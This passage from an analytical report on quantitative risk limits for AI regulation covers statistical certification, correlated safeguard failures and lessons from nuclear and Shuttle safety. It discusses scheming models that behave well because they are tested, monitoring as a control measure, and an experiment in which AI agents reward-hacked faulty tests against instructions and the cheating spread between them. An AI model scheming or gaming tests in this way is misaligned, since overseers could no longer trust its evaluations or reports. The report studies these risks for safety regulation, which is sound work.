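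Their estimates were less biased than those of the best earlier method in one-layer and four-layer models. But the earlier method tended to overestimate, and it scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a regulator of catastrophes probably would. Neither method applies directly to a catastrophe, because nobody can define one as a single token or give it a known distribution of inputs.

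### A certificate for a chosen number

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-step regulatory procedure based on statistical testing. A public authority first sets the tolerated failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. The developer then has to show that an upper bound on the system's failure rate is below the tolerated rate. Anyone can repeat the test without seeing inside the model.

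The proposed test takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and adds random variations such as glare. For each variation, it records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. It fits a normal curve to these confidences, uses the curve to estimate the probability that a wrong answer would cross a threshold, and averages that probability over many inputs. It then adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

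Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but do not certify a real system. At that level, the margin alone makes the test impractical, because a developer would need ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 billion billion, inputs to shrink it to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence. Counting failures would take 4.6 billion inputs.

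Relying on the normal curve is a further extrapolation, because a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle. When a language model was tested with random typing errors, its confidences often failed the test for normality, and in those cases the formal guarantee does not hold. The estimates were still close. In one case the estimate was 94.44 percent and the true value was 94.61 percent. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, which are central to most AI threat pathways.

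Older standards have mostly not demanded this kind of proof. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation guidance instead prescribes how engineers must develop and check the software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in a 2011 retrospective that this amounts to requiring a very low probability and then accepting insufficient evidence for it. An AI regulator that set a legal limit of one in a billion would also have to accept insufficient evidence, or else refuse every application.

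### From 3 percent to 0.25 percent

Counting failures in tests does not show that a model is safe if it behaves well because it is being tested. AI safety researchers call a model "scheming" if it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. According to one argument, scheming makes convincing safety cases unlikely for AI that outperforms top human experts, at least if companies build it within about four years. The argument uses a target of 0.25 percent total existential risk over a company's lifetime.

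Suppose the evidence from training and testing is about as favourable as anyone could hope, but still leaves a 3 percent probability that the model is scheming. The remaining gap is easiest to calculate in odds.

1. A probability of 3 percent is odds of 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or 0.0309.
2. A probability of 0.25 percent is odds of 0.0025 ÷ 0.9975, or 0.0025.
3. Evidence multiplies odds by its likelihood ratio, so the developer needs a ratio of about 12.3. Evidence 13 times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one is enough.

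Ordinary tests provide little such evidence. If an honest model always passes a test and a scheming one passes 90 percent of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.11. Reaching 12.3 would take 24 passes even if the tests were independent, and they would not be, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others.

The 13 to 1 figure is also based on the assumption that every scheming model causes a catastrophe. A developer could accept the 3 percent chance of scheming and restrict and monitor the model so closely that a scheming one would succeed less than one time in twelve. But according to the argument, there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that even a tenfold reduction of this kind can't be achieved at a price a competitive company would pay. The 0.25 percent limit also has to cover other dangers, such as a hostile state stealing the model.

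All these inputs are judgements, and the conclusion depends mostly on the prior belief, which is Littlewood and Strigini's problem again. Someone who begins at 20 percent needs a ratio of about 100 to 1, while someone who begins at 0.3 percent needs only 1.2 to 1. The argument does establish how far AI is from the limits used elsewhere. Getting from 3 percent to one in 10 million would take a ratio of about 300,000 to 1, even without allowing for mistakes in the safety case itself.

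### Components, pathways or the whole system

Developers can get more from a limited number of tests by dividing a dangerous task into milestones and starting an agent at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what these tests show about an agent that makes repeated attempts. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. If the agent had instead failed forty runs of the whole task, developers could conclude with 97.5 percent confidence only that a single run succeeds less than about 9 percent of the time. The forty milestone tests can support a much lower limit, because the agent has to pass all four milestones to complete the task.

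The chance that an agent completes the task over repeated attempts depends on what it loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the start, the forty results put that chance below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts (each a try at one milestone). If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 attempts. The difference grows as the chance of passing each milestone falls. With a 1 percent chance at each milestone and 100 attempts, an agent that starts again after every failure finishes about one time in a million, while one that keeps its progress finishes about one time in 54. These figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before, and the tests do not check this.

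A limit on components alone would therefore be testable but would not control the danger, because the same component results are compatible with very different levels of risk. A limit on each threat pathway can also fail, since pathways that each meet the limit may exceed it together. The limit should apply to the whole system. The developer can then divide it into budgets for the pathways, as Levy and Perl suggest for different causes of braking failure, and reserve some of it for pathways nobody has listed.

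Tests can then support part of each budget. Suppose a pathway's budget is one in 10 million per year, and experts expect 1,000 serious attempts a year. If 30,000 realistic trials produce no dangerous help, the chance of help per attempt is below one in 10,000. The pathway meets its budget only if an attacker who gets that help causes a catastrophe less than one time in a million, and experts have to estimate that probability.

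| Claim | What can support it in practice |
|---|---|
| Failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 long agent tasks | Direct tests |
| Failure in fewer than 1 in a million short exchanges | Direct tests, if the grader is reliable |
| Failure in fewer than 1 in a billion short exchanges | A very large test programme, or extrapolation that can be wrong by a factor of ten or much more |
| Catastrophe less than once in 5,000 years of use | Tests of components, combined with judgement about attackers and consequences |
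| Catastrophe less than once in 10 million years of use | Mostly judgement |

In the example, the tests account for a factor of 10,000, while the experts account for a factor of a million and the estimate of 1,000 attempts. A safety case that showed this split would let a regulator see that doubling the number of trials halves the estimated risk, but that if the experts had underestimated the risk by a factor of 100, it would still be 50 times the original estimate.

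## What does a limit miss when the risk model is wrong?

If experts get one quantity wrong by a factor of 100, another scenario may still include the true value. A mistake in the structure of the risk model is harder to catch. All the curves in the family come from the same calculation, so if it leaves out a way for the system to fail, every curve is too low. The mean and every scenario can then comply with the limit even when the true risk exceeds it.

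*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example of a wrong model. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the device produced 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. Planning for the highest predicted yield instead of the average would still not have protected the people exposed.

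An error in the risk model may not be visible in its family of curves. The Department of Energy found the software fault in its New Mexico model by investigating a single outlying curve. A fault that lowered all 300 curves would have produced no outlier.

### Adding the risk that the argument is unsound

Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the calculation gives P(X | A), the probability of X given A.

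P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

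The same calculation applies to an AI system. In a hypothetical case, a developer estimates that its system has a 0.00001 probability per year of causing an accident with at least 50 deaths. Reviewers see a 5 percent chance that the developer's argument is unsound, in which case they would put the risk at 1 percent per year.

0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0000095 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.00051

The total risk is 51 times the developer's estimate and two and a half times Britain's limit of 0.0002 for accidents of this size. Even if the developer refined its estimate down to one in a billion, the total would fall by only 2 percent.

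The total depends instead on the two numbers the reviewers supplied.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Total if the risk is then 0.1 percent | Total if the risk is then 1 percent | Total if the risk is then 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.000011 | 0.00002 | 0.00011 |
| 1 percent | 0.00002 | 0.00011 | 0.001 |
| 5 percent | 0.00006 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

Six of the nine combinations meet the British limit. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to have accurate values for either number, and they regard the risk given a flawed argument as the harder one to estimate. One can think of it as the risk reviewers would assign if the developer had never written the safety case. A flaw in the argument removes the reason for believing the low figure without making the system dangerous.

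Some evidence on how often careful arguments fail comes from published research. A study of medical papers estimated that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of them if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding and copying mistakes. The writers of a safety case also have a stake in its conclusion, so 5 percent seems moderate.

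Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. In 1999, physicists put the chance that a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimate. The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years. Their estimate was lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger risk.

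Doubt about an argument can therefore raise or lower the risk estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt raises the combined estimate. That reply is strong for an estimate of one in a billion and weak for one in a hundred. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there were a 90 percent chance that their reasoning was wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

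### Two low estimates that did not hold up

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched every day for 300 years and expected to lose one shuttle. But of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that a rate as low as 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The Shuttle flew 135 missions in all and lost two. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

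Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and officials predicted how deep the erosion would go with a formula that nobody had reason to trust. It matched past flights because they had fitted it to data, and even then some points lay at twice the fitted curve. They also claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. Feynman answered that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. An analyst could have varied the constants in the formula and produced a range of plausible predictions without learning whether the formula would hold on the next flight.

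The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is a less clear-cut case. It claimed to be accurate to within a factor of five. A review panel commissioned by the NRC concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) that these error bounds were "greatly understated", but it could not supply a better figure. Its reasons for doubting them included thin data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of failures with a common cause. The study's team had also examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred.

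The panel could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The study gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which had helped during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and this pushed its risk estimate up. But the panel was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the study's figures to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

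Industry analysts defended the study's central figures but doubted its error bounds. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimates that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, accepted that the bounds were perhaps understated, though not necessarily "greatly". So even people who thought reactors were safer than the study estimated doubted its error bounds. A regulator who applied a percentile rule would have relied on those bounds, which both sides distrusted.

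### Wrong inputs, missing pathways and events nobody has imagined

Wrong inputs are the easiest error to deal with, because analysts can widen the range of a doubtful quantity and redraw the curves, as EPA made the Department of Energy do in New Mexico. The wider range affects the result under both rules. For AI, the ranges may have to stay wide. Touzet and colleagues expect uncertainty from lack of knowledge to persist as long as developers keep building models the way they do now, partly because a model's behaviour in the laboratory does not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

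No range of risk estimates covers a threat pathway that the model omits. Analysts have to choose which pathways to model, and they often choose ones people already discuss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six commonly discussed risks, traces one illustrative pathway for each, gives no probabilities, and acknowledges that it is incomplete. A regulator who treated such a list as complete would leave out an unknown amount of risk.

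Lewis and colleagues faced the same question with reactors. They thought it impossible in principle to list every accident sequence, but an analyst can show that the omitted ones add little risk. They called an omission significant if it would at least double the risk. In the three years after the study appeared, nobody found a new sequence of that size, although some of the panel had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. This is moderately good evidence that the list had no significant omissions, because reactors changed little while critics went through it. AI developers cannot offer equivalent evidence, since a new model with new abilities usually arrives before anyone has spent three years looking for gaps in the old model's list.

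A limit also misses events that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues borrow Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. They point out that a probability distribution needs a set of distinct, describable outcomes, and that nobody can list them all for AI. Imagining catastrophes and asking insurers to price them adds some events to the list but does not measure the risk from those still missing.

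Operating experience covers even causes that nobody imagined, because a catastrophe is recorded whatever its cause. By 1978, large US reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. The rule of three then puts the core melt rate at no more than about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, at 95 percent confidence. For an AI model that has run for one year without a catastrophe, the same rule gives an upper limit of 3 catastrophes per year, which excludes almost nothing.

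### Giving rival models a weight

The most direct remedy is to include several models in the family and weight each one. The mean rule works unchanged, since the law of total probability applies to models as well as to inputs. But Lewis and colleagues say the calculation is valid only if the models are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility.

The Reactor Safety Study shows how much a risk estimate can depend on how analysts combine models. The team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail about once in a trillion times. In the team's other model, one failure causes the others in 1 percent of cases, which gives one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the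 arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average with equal weights would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the team's estimate.

Work on AI usually assigns no weights to rival pathway structures. Jackson and colleagues report that analysts disagree about the structure of the pathways as well as the numbers, and mostly express this disagreement through narrative or by exploring several possibilities. Weighting the rival structures would at least let reviewers see how much the verdict depends on them.

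No list of models covers every possibility, so the analyst has to add a last, catch-all scenario for "none of these is right". Ord and colleagues' formula is the simplest version, with one model and one catch-all. The three rules treat the catch-all very differently. In the invented AI case, it has a weight of 5 percent and a risk of 0.01.

- The mean rule counts it in proportion, and the system fails at 0.00051 against a limit of 0.0002.
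- A 95 percent percentile rule ignores it, because the other 95 percent of the weight complies, and the system passes.
- The every-scenario rule rejects the system, and would reject any system at all whose catch-all carried a risk above the limit, however small its weight.

A regulator who uses the every-scenario rule has to leave the catch-all scenario off the list, so the rule cannot account for the possibility that the risk model is wrong.

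The catch-all also needs a probability at each level of harm, and the limit requires extremely small ones for the largest harms. Britain's line, extended to a million deaths, allows a probability of 1 in 100 million per year. With a 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound, the system could comply only if the risk of a million deaths, given a flawed argument, were below 1 in 5 million. Reviewers will struggle to defend a number that small because the catch-all assumes they have misunderstood the system.

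Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second, independent argument to reduce the doubt. The safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three. The first was that any black hole would evaporate. The second was that if one were stable instead, it could not shed its electric charge, and natural collisions would already have produced dangerous ones. The third was that even if both of these were wrong, either the Earth would outlast the hole's growth or astronomers would see dead stars vanishing. In the AI case, if a second argument also had a 5 percent chance of failure, the chance that both fail would be 0.25 percent and the total would fall to about 0.000035, well inside the limit. The gain disappears if both arguments rest on the same mistaken assumption.

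### Judging confidence in the safety case

A regulator can also ask how confident reviewers are in the safety case as a whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this using Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Reviewers assign a probability to each claim at the bottom of the argument and to each reason for believing that a step in the argument holds. They then combine these probabilities up through the argument to the top claim.

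Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of a published safety case about cyberattacks. It claims that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support it, and for illustration they gave these confidence levels:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day | 0.6 |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 |
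| The system goes offline within 1 more day | 0.8 |

The three confidence values multiply to 0.43, and four side-claims about the reasoning reduce this to 0.2. A second method subtracts the sum of the components' doubts from 1, which gives the lowest overall confidence consistent with those doubts, however the components depend on one another. The doubts here add up to more than 1, so this method gives zero.

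To reach 95 percent confidence in this fragment, reviewers would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each of its seven components. A full safety case has many more components, and with 70 at 99 percent each, the product is about 50 percent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that reviewers could justify even 99.3 percent confidence in a claim about future events.

Some of this fall comes from the method, because multiplying treats the components as independent and all of them as necessary. It also lowers the score of a developer who splits an argument into smaller, better-supported steps, much as the every-scenario rule penalises a developer who lists more scenarios. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers raise the result by hand to compensate, which brings back the subjective judgement that the numbers were meant to constrain. They recommend these probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

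A mean rule can use a confidence level only after someone converts it into a risk. Confidence of 0.2 means an 80 percent chance that the argument fails to support its claim, not an 80 percent chance of disaster, so the calculation must also include the risk if the argument fails. If that risk is the 1 percent used above, meeting the British limit requires doubt about the whole argument to stay below about 1.9 percent, or 99.7 percent confidence in each of seven components. For a limit of one in ten million, each component can have at most about a one in 700,000 chance of error, even if the risk estimate itself is zero.

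Published AI safety cases rarely include an assessment of confidence in their claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no analysis of how confident Google DeepMind needed to be in each claim. It recommends that reviewers form their own view of the weakest parts of a case, then ask the developer for a confidence assessment, or at least for what it considers the weakest parts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example whose top claim is a target of 1 in 10,000, and lists among the example's open doubts that nobody derived that number or assessed confidence in it.

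Developers can also game a confidence score, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that a manipulated score gives an illusion of rigour. It recommends that developers record why they dismissed each doubt, so that reviewers can check the dismissals. The recorded reasons are probably more useful to a regulator than the score, because a number such as 0.9 gives reviewers no reasoning to test.

### A floor under the estimates

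Another option is to refuse to believe any estimate below a certain value. The NRC's 1979 instructions come close to this. They required staff who compared the study's overall risk estimate with other risks to mention how hard it is to trust estimates far below what experience has shown, but they set no cutoff. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the Lewis panel, went further and doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in such an estimate.

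A simple floor on risk estimates never separates a good system from a bad one. Suppose a regulator replaces every estimate below 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 10,000. If the limit is 1 in 5,000, a system with an estimate below the floor passes either way. If the limit is 1 in a million, every system fails, whatever its developer does. A regulator can still learn from the floor that some limits are too low for anyone to show that a system meets them.

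Applying the floor to each pathway is worse because it rewards developers for listing fewer pathways. If each counts for at least 1 in 100,000, a developer who lists 20 has used up the whole British limit, while one who lists 5 has used a quarter of it. Adding a fixed allowance for model error to the total avoids this incentive, and a mean rule can include it because the allowance is equivalent to the catch-all scenario. The regulator can then lower the allowance for developers who produce independent arguments or let outsiders repeat their calculations, two of the remedies that Ord and colleagues recommend.

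### Requirements without a probability

Some safety requirements don't use probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Under such a rule, an AI developer would have to show that one broken filter, one stolen password or one careless employee could not cause a catastrophe, but would not have to estimate how often these failures happen. The rule does not restrict combinations of failures. It also gives no figure that a regulator could add to a mean risk estimate, so it has to be a separate condition.

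Such a condition can limit harm from causes that nobody listed. A developer who can withdraw a model within a day limits the damage from unforeseen attacks as well as foreseen ones. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on this kind of resilience where the hazards are unknown in advance. But the developer can withdraw the model in response only if someone notices the attack, and Barrett and colleagues concede that a developer may not be able to be confident of detecting something new and unknown.

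## What does a limit miss when failures are correlated?

A rule against single failures does not cover combinations of failures. Developers usually argue that these are rare because several safeguards would have to fail at once. Suppose an AI system has a filter that misses one in 1,000 dangerous requests and a monitor that misses one in 1,000 dangerous answers. If they fail independently, both fail one time in a million, so two ordinary safeguards are enough to meet a strict limit.

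Now suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a language that neither handles well. If each fails 0.001 of the time, both fail together at least 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of the time, or once in 20,000. That is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. Reliability engineers call the 5 percent share the beta factor. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would leave the joint rate at about one in 20,000. Making each of the two safeguards ten times more reliable would cut joint failures a hundredfold if failures were independent, but only about tenfold if the 5 percent share stayed the same.

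### Shared ignorance

Uncertainty about a shared failure rate can also correlate two safeguards, as George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan pointed out in 1981. Suppose the filter and the monitor use the same design and have no common causes of failure, but nobody is sure how often the design fails. Experts give a 90 percent chance that the rate is 0.0005 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.0055, which average 0.001. The chance that both safeguards fail is 0.00000025 at the lower rate and 0.00003025 at the higher rate. The weighted average is 0.00000325, over three times the 0.000001 from multiplying the two average rates, because if the design is worse than expected, both safeguards are worse.

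In general, if both safeguards have the same unknown failure rate q, then

mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

so multiplying the average rates leaves out the variance. For a lognormal distribution, the correct figure is exp(σ²) times the product of the averages. Analysts often state the width of a lognormal as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. An error factor of 10 means that σ = ln 10 ÷ 1.645 = 1.40, so the correct figure is exp(1.96), or about seven times the product. With three safeguards it is exp(3σ²), or about 360 times.

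| Number of safeguards, each failing once in 1,000 times on average | Independent, rates known | 5 percent of failures disable all of them | Same unknown rate, error factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2.8 million |

The mean rule accounts for shared ignorance only if the computer draws one value for the unknown failure rate in each scenario and uses it for both safeguards. If it draws a separate value for each safeguard, the mean is one in a million, so the system wrongly passes a limit of one in 250,000. The 95th percentile is almost four times too low. The every-scenario rule is less vulnerable to this error if the analyst also tests extreme combinations, because they include the case in which both rates are high. Neither rule can account for common causes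 of failure that the risk model leaves out.

Nuclear analysts call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains that it arises whenever analysts estimate the failure rates of several similar components from the same data. The US standard for reactor risk models requires analysts to account for it, at least where it is significant. Ignoring it can also make a computer program discard a combination of failures as too improbable to matter, which lowers the estimated total further.

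Even so, the correction to a whole reactor's core damage frequency is often very small. According to Choi, this is because many different accidents contribute to the total, so no group of similar components dominates it, and because data from the plant replace some of the shared estimates. An AI safety case is less likely to have either advantage. It may depend on a few safeguards that all use the same language model, and no developer has long records of how each one performs.

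### Do separately made systems fail separately?

The 5 percent in the example is invented, but researchers have measured how often separately written programs fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested a method that some engineers had proposed for critical software, in which several teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

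Twenty-three of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them too. Several students had made the same geometry mistakes, such as overlooking one of the two ways three points can lie on a line.

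The published counts allow a rough estimate of the beta factor. An average program failed about 700 times, and an average pair failed together 13 times, so a second program failed on about 2 percent of the inputs on which the first failed. Joint failure was about 36 times as frequent as independence predicts (0.4 times per pair). Knight and Leveson cautioned that other problems might give other results, and that voting might still be worthwhile with more versions.

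*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool or the language did not remove the overlap.

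Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method, which is reasonable for ordinary software. Two other figures would matter more to a regulator of catastrophes. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed less than once in a million inputs on average. Voting removed the rare program with thousands of failures, but the remaining failures were shared, and the count at the 95th percentile fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups of three.

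Using more varied programs recovers only part of the reliability lost to correlated failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain they would have produced if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, they achieved less than 30 percent of that gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt.

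Language models also share wrong answers outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for the other factors.

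Because more accurate models tend to make more correlated errors, better models may not make joint failures rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that better models halve each safeguard's failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, while the shared part of the failures grows from 5 to 10 percent. Both safeguards still fail together once in 20,000 times. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question, so their 60 percent is not a beta factor.

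A benchmark on Colombian law shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A developer could take advantage of this by letting any single model block an answer, as a safeguard often can, but the system would then also block many good answers.

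### Which alignment techniques fail together?

Developers also combine safety techniques during training, but the evidence here is much weaker. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider seven techniques for aligning models (making their aims match what people intend) and judge which of seven conditions might cause each one to fail. They did no experiments and describe the analysis as exploratory.

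They find the most overlap among three techniques that are cheap and easy to add to current training methods. One rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, another uses ratings from a second AI model, and the third uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In their analysis, five conditions threaten all three:

- extremely high capabilities, or a sudden jump in them
- a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour
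- narrow retraining that makes a model misbehave broadly
- tasks in which checking an answer is as hard as producing it
- good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations

Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they are independent and one in ten if they always fail together. The truth may well lie between these extremes, but even a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeats all ten means the system has at least a 1 percent chance of failing.

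The most useful result is about combinations of safeguards. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty. The two methods share only the last condition on the list. Nobody has yet shown that debate works for training the most capable models, but the comparison could help a regulator identify which pairs of safeguards deserve some credit for independence.

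### Failures that spread

Failures can coincide without a shared cause, because one failure can trigger the next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists the two mechanisms separately. In monoculture collapse, agents that use similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. In conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them.

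In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured the second mechanism in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade writing code that merely satisfied the tests. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it.

Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent when the record showed only honest work. Taken at face value, these rates mean that assuming independence greatly understates how often two agents both cheat. If each cheats 7 percent of the time independently, both cheat 0.5 percent of the time. If the second copies an accepted cheat 94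 percent of the time, both cheat 6.6 percent of the time, 13 times as often.

Cheating spread among agents even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then had the cheat in their record also cheated. In 12 networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and let each agent read the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 percent after one round to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent.

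The results differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which a teammate's accepted cheat was in the record. Even with the model that copied most, the cheating did not continue when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is unclear how often such a cascade would start by itself, or whether agents would copy something more dangerous. Still, the results show that a developer cannot model a team's risk using the failure rate of one agent tested alone.

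### Several companies, one failure

The same arithmetic applies to companies whose products share a model, software supplier or safety technique. Suppose five companies each have a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a failure that kills 1,000 people. Each system is at the British limit for 1,000 deaths, extrapolated from HSE's figure for 50 deaths.

| | Failures independent | All five fail together |
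|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance per year of at least 1,000 deaths | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance per year of at least 2,000 deaths | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance per year of at least 5,000 deaths | Almost zero | 1 in 100,000 |

Expected harms add up whatever the correlation, so the first row is the same in both columns. Shared failure makes the events rarer and larger. No company's own exceedance curve shows this, since each curve stops at 1,000 deaths. The extended British line allows 5,000 deaths with a probability of 1 in 500,000 per year, so the shared failure exceeds it by a factor of five although every company complies. It would exceed a line with the steeper Dutch slope, drawn through the same starting point, by a factor of 25.

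Correlation can matter even when the companies share few of their failures. If 5 percent of each company's failures were common to all five, the chance of 5,000 deaths would be 1 in 2 million per year. That is within the British line but slightly above the 1 in 2.5 million that the Dutch slope would allow.

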